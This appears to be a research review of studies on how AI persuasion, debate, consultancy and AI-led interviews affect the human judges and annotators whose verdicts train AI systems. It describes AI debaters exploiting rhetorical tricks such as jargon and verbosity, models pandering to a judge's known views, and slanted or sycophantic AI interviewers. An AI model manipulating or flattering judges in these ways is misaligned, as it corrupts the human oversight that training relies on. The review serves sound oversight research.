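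Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. If someone's first rating was above five, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below five, it argued for strictness. Acts with low first ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and acts with high ones fell from about 7.5 to 7.0. Since the chatbot always argued towards the middle, some of this movement could be regression to the mean, where extreme first ratings tend to be followed by less extreme ones. Average ratings did not change for acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot, but these included both high and low first ratings, whose drifts towards the middle could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that they say rule out regression to the mean.

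### Actions

AI systems can change what people do as well as what they say. This matters because a developer might look to people's behaviour to learn more about their values, since people can say one thing and do another. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 UK adults, some of whom talked with an AI that asked them to sign a real petition. This group was more likely to sign than people who had a neutral conversation, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

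Their attitudes changed much less. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, but increased signing mostly among people who did. Many of the additional signatures therefore came from people acting on a view they already held. A developer who used signatures to measure values would mistake these for a change in what people care about.

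The paper also reports no correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because it rests on 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. With eight conditions, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8.

In the 2026 comparison with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked with an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked with a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Signing a petition takes little effort and no one could give more than £1, so neither result shows what an AI could persuade people to do that required a real sacrifice.

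### How long the shifts last

Researchers have measured several of these effects again later. The follow-up periods and measures differ too much for a strict comparison, but the shifts in attitudes to policies clearly faded.

| What changed | Study | Soon after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Down 20% on average | No significant change after two months |
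| Attitudes to policies | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | About 10 points (GPT-4o) | 36–42% of the effect left after one month |
| Attitudes to policies | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Following moral rules | Lyu and colleagues | d of 0.90 between groups | d of 0.53 after two weeks |
| Following consequences | Lyu and colleagues | d of 0.98 between groups | d of 0.73 after two weeks |
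| Donations | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 21.3 pence of £1 | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |

In the elections studied in *Persuading voters*, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. The small effect left after five to ten months makes it harder to argue that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The moral studies followed people for two weeks, so they can't show whether moral judgements hold up better than policy attitudes over several months.

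For training data, though, the immediate effect matters most, because developers record a judge's verdict straight after the judge reads the argument. If the judge's view drifts back over the following months, the reward model is still trained on that verdict.

### Influence that people don't notice

People seem to be poor at noticing when an argument has swayed them, which makes it hard to allow for its influence. When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. Yet the judgements they thought they would have made on their own still differed depending on which advice they had read. They expected other participants to be more easily influenced, estimating that only 67% would have made the same judgement without the advice.

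An AI system can also influence people without openly arguing. Teng and colleagues describe a study in which writing assistants with a built-in slant shifted people's attitudes on social issues, even when the researchers had warned them about the slant. An annotator who drafts the reasons for a choice with an AI's help could be influenced in the same way.

Teng and colleagues believe that their participants were unaware of the chatbot's purpose, because the participants rated it no more convincing than the neutral chatbot. This is weak evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to change their mind and still not find it especially convincing.

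A model may also argue better for some positions than for others. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied 616 people who had spoken conversations with GPT-4o about a contested social and political topic. The model was most persuasive when the researchers told it to argue for the position it already leaned towards. If this is true generally, a developer who assigns positions to AI consultants at random won't get equally strong arguments for each position, and the judges' verdicts will partly reflect the model's leaning.

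### Would paid judges be harder to move?

The participants in these experiments were giving their own opinions. None of the experiments tested people paid by a developer to judge, which is a different task. Paid judges might resist the arguments better because they know their job is to evaluate, have time to check, or have seen many such arguments before.

The experiments offer little evidence that knowing about the persuasion is enough to resist it. The voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them, some of Krügel's participants knew that their adviser was a chatbot, and the users of slanted writing assistants were warned, but all three groups still shifted their answers. Expertise may not help much either, since the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments showed framing effects as large as other academics did. But framing is a change of wording, not an argument, and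 philosophers have far more practice in finding faults with arguments.

There is better reason to expect some resistance from judges who examine the AI's arguments closely. The result on absurd reasons suggests that people don't accept just anything, and the participants who missed false claims were neither told to look for them nor rewarded for finding them. A developer can add that incentive by paying judges more for correct verdicts, but only on questions of fact and the factual parts of value-laden questions, because the other parts have no correct verdict.

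If judges were as easy to move as the participants in the 2026 experiments, the effect on training would be large. Suppose that 40 of 100 judges prefer output A before hearing any argument, and 60 prefer B. An AI consultant then argues for A. If 48% of those who preferred B switch, and nobody switches the other way, A gets 69 votes. A's fitted reward minus B's goes from −0.41 to 0.80, so the reward model would learn the opposite preference. This is close to a worst case, because the experiments' participants had long conversations, and some might have crossed the middle of the scale without any persuasion.

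Researchers could measure the effect on judges directly by randomly assigning which answer the consultant defends. If 60% of judges pick A when the consultant argues for A, and 40% pick it when the consultant argues for B, the assigned side produces a 20-point gap. Researchers could then show the same arguments to people who are asked only for their own view. If the gap were the same in both groups, the instruction to evaluate would have made no difference to it.

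## Does hearing both sides in a debate protect the judge?

In a consultancy, nobody contradicts the adviser. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether adding an opponent helps human judges, mostly on questions of fact, where they can count how often the judge is right.

### Evidence the judge can't see

The earliest results were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, and their second paper reported the same for two-turn debates. Both used questions about long texts from a collection called QuALITY. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes these as short debates without full access to the information.

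Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with the same collection by letting the debaters read the story and quote from it while the judge saw only the debate. In the comparison condition, a single consultant who had also read the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time. When people played the debaters and consultants, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Guessing would have given 50%, and the researchers put the upper limit at about 92.5%. The ten-point difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

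Debate's advantage disappeared when AI systems took over these roles. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancies. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. The AI systems were also bad at arguing for the wrong answer, which made AI consultants less misleading than human ones. Having an opponent was evidently not enough to help judges, who did best when the opponent also produced evidence.

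Judges differed in skill, too. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. If every judge had an 84% chance of being right each time, a given pair would get all 36 right about once in 500 attempts. The researchers picked this pair after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence, but luck is unlikely to explain their whole record.

Language models soon became better debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the text from the judge, and this time human judges did better with AI debates than with AI consultancies. They struggled especially when the consultant was wrong. Judges agreed more often with more persuasive consultants and became less accurate, but their accuracy rose when the researchers made debaters more persuasive.

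Some arithmetic helps explain the fall. Suppose a consultant is right half the time, and judges agree with it in a fraction *a* of the cases where it is right and a fraction *b* of the cases where it is wrong. Their accuracy is then (a + 1 − b)/2. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, the same as guessing. Greater persuasiveness improves accuracy only if it raises *a* more than it raises *b*. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, and the side with the evidence can gain more.

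Michael and Khan's experiments succeeded where Parrish's failed, but they differed from hers in both the length of the debates and what the debaters could reveal, so the human experiments alone can't show which difference mattered. Work with AI judges suggests that hidden evidence matters a great deal. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones on many kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), found that debate helped only when the debaters could classify answers better than the judge could. Even the first debate experiment hid evidence from the judge, who saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit that the debaters saw in full.

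It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the debaters answering each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested this with a condition they call double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser replies to the other. Any further gain from a real debate must then come from refutation. Double consultancy was the strongest of their comparison conditions, so some of the protection may come from knowing that a case exists for the other answer.

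For questions that involve values, these experiments are most informative about the factual parts, such as whether a nearby clinic gives away the medicine a family needs.

### Judges who already hold a view

People usually come to a value-laden question with an opinion, and they tend to favour information that supports it (confirmation bias). In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps such judges assess claims about COVID-19, a subject that divides people. From a pool of 650, they recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

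Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, who argued for the wrong answer about half of the time. Judges could ask questions, and the advisers cited sources. There were 448 sessions of each type, though far fewer independent judges than sessions. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
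|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 percentage points, and sceptics by 4.7. Those figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. Debate itself improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The mainstream figure is larger because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. The sceptics' 4.7 points could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

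When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched in about 60% of sessions, compared with 14% when the consultant agreed. By Rahman and colleagues' own counts, judges deferred to a consultant that disagreed with them more often than they resisted, although they write that disagreement often triggered resistance. Mainstream judges who began with the correct answer kept it 39.5% of the time against a consultant arguing for the wrong one, while sceptics kept it 60.9% of the time. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts of the pandemic also distrust a confident AI.

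Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. They switched from wrong to right in about 15.5% of debates, nearly twice as often as the reverse. The study had no group that answered twice without hearing any arguments, and some of these changes would probably have happened anyway. But accuracy rose after debates, whereas random changes would have pulled it down towards 50%.

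Judges who were sure of a wrong answer were the hardest to correct. After a debate, judges corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they had started with low confidence in, but only 33.3% of those they had started with high confidence in. Irving and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty with biased judges.

The study is a weaker test of conviction than it appears. Before hearing any argument, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and sceptics 62%, so their general beliefs hardly affected how well they judged these claims. A stricter test would use questions that the judges' beliefs lead them to answer wrongly.

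Carro and colleagues designed such a test using little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. In each condition, about half of the judges started with the true general belief and half with the false one. Each judge saw a single debate or consultancy, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser, and no adviser had a hidden text to quote.

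Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after) and made judges more confident. The size of the gain from debate is doubtful, because the percentages imply that only 92 people judged debates in this condition, and their starting accuracy was unusually low. The study's other four groups all started between 50% and 52%. If the debate judges started low by chance, some of the 16-point rise would have happened without a debate. With so few judges, the difference between the final accuracies (57.6% and 48.8%) could also be due to chance.

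A separate group read the same kind of debate before a group discussion, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. The rise was not significant after correction for the number of tests, but it started from a normal level and is probably the better estimate. The discussion that followed did not improve accuracy further. Combining individual verdicts by majority vote, instead of by discussion, gave the right answer 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. These votes are based on the same people's answers, so they aren't independent confirmation.

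Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different claim on the same topic, to test whether the benefit of a debate transfers. For example, a judge who had read about policy in the 1970s might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign of transfer. But the confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the benefit may not transfer.

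Developers can't use a human judge for every training debate, so it matters whether debate also helps AI judges. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Debate slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy when it was instructed to hold the true general belief, from 91.4% to 93.4%, and lowered it when it was instructed to hold the false one, from 13.1% to 8.1%. This seems to fit Irving and Askell's conjecture that debate makes good judges better and bad ones worse. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when given the false belief. A model told to play someone with a belief may also be following instructions rather than weighing evidence.

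### When the adviser is usually right

In all of these comparisons, consultants have to argue for the wrong answer about half of the time. This is useful for measuring how easily judges are misled, but real AI systems are right more often, and people know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore told 192 people that a version of GPT-4 was correct most of the time but not always. The questions were difficult, and the model was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking with it freely, and the other half went straight to the conversation.

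Seeing both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but it gave no overall advantage, presumably because people also doubted the model more when it was right. If the model is right on three questions in four, a 12-point gain on the questions it gets wrong adds three points to overall accuracy, and a four-point loss on the rest cancels those three points.

The same reasoning changes how to read Rahman's result. The study's counts imply that judges sided with the consultant about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. At those rates, they would have been about as accurate as the judges of debates if the consultant had been right 70% of the time, and more accurate with a better consultant. For everyday questions, then, trusting a good adviser may work as well as hearing a debate. Debate matters more when the adviser may have a reason to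 mislead, or when its errors would do the most harm.

Checking the answer independently didn't remove the bias either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched the model's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. On a value-laden question, someone who already knows which answer the AI favours may take its arguments for that side more seriously, and no later search could show that they were mistaken.

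### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

In these experiments, the debaters tried to win mainly by presenting evidence. A debater trained to win might also learn to sound scholarly or to hide a weak case with wordiness. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such tricks on human judges.

They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. One AI debater accused Fiona Duncan, the real thief, whose pointed heels had left marks in the carpet. The other accused an innocent colonel with large coat pockets. In every story, the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the puzzle had most often thought guilty. Each debater spoke three times, to retell the facts, make an accusation and rebut the other side. Debaters could choose which facts to stress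 but could not invent any, and the judges never saw the original story.

For each story the researchers wrote one plain debate. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a particular weakness:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts it gave first and makes them the frame for everything else.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
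- **Jargon:** legal or forensic terms make the argument sound more expert.
- **Verbosity:** the debater speaks at greater length and adds another supporting reason.

The researchers applied each trick to each side, in two versions. This gave 16 manipulated debates and one plain one per story, or 68 debates in all. Before showing any to people, they had six AI models judge every debate. They kept a manipulated version only if at least one model's judgement shifted towards the manipulated side and none shifted away from it. If a version failed, they generated another.

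Each of the 369 human judges read one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for choosing the real culprit. On average, a manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. Only about 75 people judged each one, so none of these estimates was statistically significant alone, and the data can't show whether one manipulation works better than another.

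Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that side used a trick and 49.7% when the other side did. Liu and colleagues report half of this 17-point gap, 8.6 points, as the shift. The framing effects described earlier are measured as the full gap and are typically about ten points, so the comparable figure here is 17. If two debaters were otherwise evenly matched, the one who used the trick would win about 59 debates in 100, and training would reward it for that.

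Arguing for the truth helped a debater much less in these stories. Judges picked the real culprit about 52% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. The researchers had deliberately chosen innocent suspects who made convincing culprits, so arguing for the truth would probably help more in other debates.

The comparison with plain debates is harder to interpret. When neither side used a trick, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used one. On these figures, tricks helped only the second speaker. But there were only four plain debates, judged by 72 people, so chance could move that share by about ten points either way. The statistical model, in which a trick helps both sides equally, gives an estimate of 61% for plain debates. The experiment shows that it matters which side uses the trick, but not that a debater does better with it than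 without it.

The 8.6 points come from tricks that had already worked on at least one AI judge during screening, so they may be a poor guide to the usual effect of jargon or long speeches. They may still be a reasonable warning about trained debaters, because a developer who trains debaters against an AI judge would select for tricks in a similar way, and much more intensively. However, Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use, and didn't test whether training would produce them.

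A more important limitation is that the opponent never responded to the trick. When the researchers rewrote one side, they left the other side's speeches as they were in the plain debate, so no debater could point out that a technical term meant nothing or that there was a third possibility. Debate is meant to protect the judge through such rebuttals. The experiment shows that judges don't reliably see through tricks on their own, even after hearing the other side's case. To find out whether debate fails as a remedy, the researchers would need another condition in which the opponent may attack the trick. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so we can't tell whether the same tricks would have worked better without an opponent.

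The verbose speeches also included an extra reason, and a judge who gives weight to that reason is not obviously biased. The other three tricks added no supporting evidence, so they are clearer examples of influence that a judge would want to resist.

### Noticing the trick

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked judges whether they had noticed biased argument, and from which side. Of the 297 people who judged a manipulated debate, 88 correctly named the biased side. Those 88 voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

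Judges were asked about bias after they gave their verdict, and people who have just decided against a debater may be more inclined to call that debater biased. This could produce the association even if nobody noticed a trick beforehand, so the association doesn't establish that noticing a trick protects people from it. Judges also reported bias in 49% of the plain debates, nearly as often as in the manipulated ones (55%), so many of them were probably guessing.

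Judges who correctly named the side using the trick were about as accurate about the culprit as everyone else (52% against 51%). This makes sense because the real culprit's accuser used the trick in half of the debates, so a judge who distrusts any speaker who uses jargon will sometimes reject a true accusation. To do better, judges have to discount the style and still weigh the evidence.

Judges who were familiar with the trick followed it as often as those who weren't. Even judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, accuracy rose from 61.3% for all verdicts to 75.0% for the most confident 28%. A developer therefore can't assume that confident verdicts are safe to train on without testing this for the kind of debate in question.

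Some judges explained their choice, and their accuracy seems to have depended on their reasons. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 who cited physical evidence were right, compared with four of the 16 who cited something else. Many of the others focused on the colonel's pockets. The pattern didn't hold in every story, and in one the judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse.

### Speaking first and speaking last

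Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. The difference was larger in the plain debates, at 75% versus 32%. They conclude that people favour the first speaker.

Their design can't establish this. The truthful side always spoke first in two mysteries and always second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second. The stories in the second pair differ by 22 points, as much as the supposed effect of order, although both had the same order. To separate the effect of order from differences between the stories, the researchers would have to run each story in both orders.

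The six AI models' results give some reason to doubt that the first pair of stories was easier. In the plain debates, the models found the culprit in five of 12 attempts when the truthful side spoke first and in eight of 12 when it spoke second, the reverse of the human pattern. This evidence is weak because there were so few attempts, and people and models may find different stories difficult.

Other studies of AI judges found advantages for the side that answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the AI judge of sequential debates favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, by far more than chance would explain. In this format, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying and also has the last word. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025),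 an AI jury sided with the opposition in 71.7% of 60 debates, although the researchers had tried to choose balanced topics. The researchers could not explain this imbalance and did not rely on the jury's verdicts.

Researchers can avoid some of this by having both debaters write at the same time, without seeing each other's latest speech. They can then show the same pair of speeches in either order. Rahman and Carro both used simultaneous debates. The judge must still read one speech first, so a developer who never varies the order could train a system on judgements that reflect the reading order as well as the arguments.

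### When no answer is known to be right

All the human judges in these experiments faced questions with known answers, so their accuracy is only indirect evidence about value-laden questions. A debate can help someone learn what happened to a necklace without helping them decide how severely to punish the thief. A judge's prior convictions may also be part of the answer about punishment, instead of an obstacle to it.

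Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment used value-laden questions, though with an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. From 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity, they kept the 145 on which each of four models kept its answer when the question was reworded. The four models then debated one another. Since nobody could mark the verdicts right or wrong, the researchers measured which debater won.

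Models won more often when they defended the answer they had given before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means arguing for what one doesn't believe. A simpler explanation is that the judge may have agreed with the debaters' original answers before the debate began, since it was also a language model, probably trained on similar material. On a given question, it chose the same answer in about 85% of the debates, whichever models were debating. This fell to 78% in consultancies, so a single adviser moved it from its usual answer more often.

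The researchers also let the models choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the models' own. Models often switched to the side the judge would favour, in debates as well as in consultancies, so having an opponent didn't prevent pandering. If both debaters can choose their side and know the judge's opinion, the judge may hear two versions of the same view.

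An experiment with human judges and value-laden questions would need a measure of success other than accuracy. Researchers could adapt Irving and Askell's résumé test by varying the wording of a question instead of the names on résumés. They would describe the same choice between medical programmes to half of the participants in terms of lives saved and to the other half in terms of lives lost. In each half, some people would answer directly and the rest would judge a debate. If answers differed less between the two wordings among those who judged a debate than among those who answered directly, the debate would have helped, whichever programme is better.

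Such an experiment would need about 3,100 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that debate had halved a typical framing effect of ten percentage points. The debate experiments described here that report their number of human judges had between 68 and 507. About 125 people per group would be enough if the wording had as large an effect as in the original disease problem, where the gap was 50 points.

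A smaller gap would not be enough to show that debate protects judges, because debate could also shrink the gap by making them stubborn. Judges who ignored the debaters and applied a fixed rule would not be affected by wording or speaking order. Researchers would therefore also have to change something that *should* matter, such as whether a nearby clinic gives the medicine away, and check that debate judges respond to it at least as much as people who answer directly.

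They could also repeat the debate several times with different debaters and see whether the judges divide in the same way. If the result depended heavily on which debater was more skilful, a developer would be training on debating skill. Agreement between the debates would be only partly reassuring, since every pair of debaters might have appealed to the same prejudice.

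## Does discussion give better answers than direct questions?

Unlike in a debate, nobody is trying to win in some of the procedures researchers have developed, where people talk a question over with an interviewer, a mediator or each other. Talking may bring up things that a choice between A and B would not, but it also lets whoever runs the conversation steer it. Researchers differ on what makes the resulting answers better. Some check whether the answers predict what a person will say later. Others look at whether people agree with each other, endorse the result or have learned something.

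### Interviews by an AI

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people by text for five minutes. Before each question, they gave it the topic and the conversation so far, and told it to ask whatever would reveal most about the person's views. GPT-4 then used the transcript to estimate how likely the person was to say yes to each of a set of new cases, and the researchers compared these estimates with the person's own answers. They call the method generative active task elicitation (GATE), and tried it with three kinds of question: invented cases to judge, yes-or-no questions and open-ended ones.

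One of their topics was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 might ask about a starving person stealing bread that would otherwise go to waste. A comparison group spent up to five minutes writing down their views, and GPT-4 made its predictions from what they wrote. About 30 people used each method, and everyone then judged 28 cases.

Li and colleagues counted a method as better if it predicted these later judgements more accurately and took less of the participant's time. If GPT-4 gave "yes" an 80% chance, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Interviews did about as well as people's own written statements on stealing bread, and significantly better on what people like to read and what they think a valid email address looks like. Participants generally found interviews no more demanding than writing, and said the interviews raised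 considerations they had not thought of.

The study had so few people per method that it could easily have missed a moderate advantage on the moral question. It also didn't test ordinary annotation, in which people label ready-made cases, on that question. Open-ended interviews did beat annotation at predicting which articles people would want to read.

A stated rule can be a poor guide to someone's judgements. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". This is a reason to use interviewers who test a rule on particular cases.

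Accurate prediction doesn't show that an interview left people's views unchanged. An interviewer could talk someone into a new view and then predict it accurately. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) checked for this by comparing the final answers of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written statements. They saw no difference. But on the bread question they compared about 90 people with 30, so chance alone could move the gap on any one case by about 20 percentage points either way. An influence as large as a typical framing effect, about ten points, could have gone unnoticed unless it pushed many cases in the same direction. The people who wrote statements had also just spent several minutes thinking about the topic, so the comparison included no one who answered without thinking about it first.

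### What the interviewer adds

Interviewers can influence answers without meaning to. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. The students estimated about 41 miles an hour when the question used the verb "smashed into", and about 32 when it used "contacted". People also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking, which survey researchers call an interviewer effect. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gives a short account of this effect.

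A questionnaire that people fill in alone largely avoids interviewer effects and gives everyone the same wording. But it can't clarify a question or follow up an interesting reply, as *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) points out. An AI interviewer can do both, though no two people then answer quite the same questions.

This matters most for constructed preferences. A question about starvation makes people more likely to give weight to hunger in their next judgement. Early replies can also determine what the rest of the interview covers. In one transcript that Li and colleagues reproduce, a participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and the AI was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the AI asked how running might help people cope with a disaster.

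Recent studies of AI interviewers are encouraging on other aspects of quality. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), people interviewed by an AI in a text chat stayed on topic as consistently as people interviewed by trained humans, and their answers were about as specific. The AI also collected more material per minute. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review, suggests that AI interviewers may be particularly useful for subjects such as money and sex, where people may give a human interviewer the respectable answer.

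In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), participants rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality, and the interviews brought out arguments that a long standard questionnaire had missed. But participants' impressions are weak evidence that the interviewer was impartial, because people in Krügel and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing how ChatGPT's moral advice influenced them.

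An AI interviewer could also be sycophantic. It might ask a person who leans towards leniency only about sympathetic thieves, and so confirm their first answer. Direct tests of leading questions from AI interviewers are hard to find. Researchers could randomly assign people to an interviewer that dwells on the hungry thief or one that dwells on the struggling baker, then ask both groups to judge the same cases. The difference between the groups' judgements would show how far a slanted interview can move people's answers. A third group, interviewed in the ordinary way, would show whether the usual questions already lean in either direction.

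### Asking which value is wiser

Li and colleagues tried to predict individuals. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to combine many people's values into something a developer could train on. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, for a procedure with four steps:

1. The participant chooses one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and says what the chatbot should consider in its reply.
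2. GPT-4 interviews the participant and writes a "values card", which lists what they would pay attention to in such a choice. If they begin with a slogan, GPT-4 may ask what good the slogan protects, or about a time when they lived by it. They can edit the card until they are satisfied.
3. GPT-4 picks pairs of related cards and writes stories about people who move from one value to the other. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.
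4. If most participants say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one.

The resulting network, which the researchers call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. One arrow runs from giving someone a list of different viewpoints to helping them put their own understanding into words. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A value scores well if people judge it wiser than other values that score well. If people judge A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, some of the support for A passes to C, even if nobody compared C with B.

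Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that this would let relevant experience count without anyone choosing experts in advance. They looked at "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is only one value on one topic, and about 13 of the 60 relevant conversations produced it.

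"Better" here mostly meant that participants endorsed the procedure. About 89% felt well represented, and about 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The researchers also ran two comparison studies on pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's. Anthropic had used it to collect principles for an AI from the public. The moral graph got higher ratings than pol.is on every relevant survey question.

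These ratings are useful because people may reject an AI trained on values they don't recognise, but the ratings don't establish that the cards were accurate. People in Wu's experiment rarely objected to swapped answers, so some participants might also accept a well-written card that described someone else's value. A researcher could test this by occasionally showing people another participant's card.

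The stories are a more serious weakness. The researchers had GPT-4 write each one to make the change seem a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that this makes the method vulnerable to the model's bias, and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway participants. As a safeguard, participants can answer "no" or "not sure", but a participant who reads only the case for moving from A to B is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

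A simple test would be to write a second story in which someone moves from B to A, and show each version to a random half of participants. If most people in both groups said "wiser", the arrow from A to B would reflect how the story was told.

Such a test would also help interpret the graph's consistency. The graph contained only one small loop, in which judgements run in a circle (B is wiser than A, C than B, and A than C). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that people could make coherent judgements of wisdom. But GPT-4 proposed the direction of each change, and if its proposals followed a consistent ranking, participants who merely went along with the stories would also have produced few loops. Each arrow also rests on few judgements. At three stories per person, 500 people make 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per arrow on average.

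Participants' broad agreement also covers less than it may seem to. They were deciding how a chatbot should advise someone about an abortion, and people who disagree about abortion itself can still agree that the chatbot should listen and not push its own agenda.

### Writing a statement for the group

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained an AI to mediate between members of small groups in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

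The members, usually five, never talk to each other directly. Each privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election and sends the best drafts to the group. Members rank the drafts and write private criticisms of the winner. The system then revises the statement, and the members rank the new versions.

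Endorsement was again one measure of success. In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and earned a bonus for each statement that the others preferred to the AI's. The others preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals. They also wrote somewhat shorter statements, but members still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Members ranked revised statements higher when the system had received their criticisms than when it had not.

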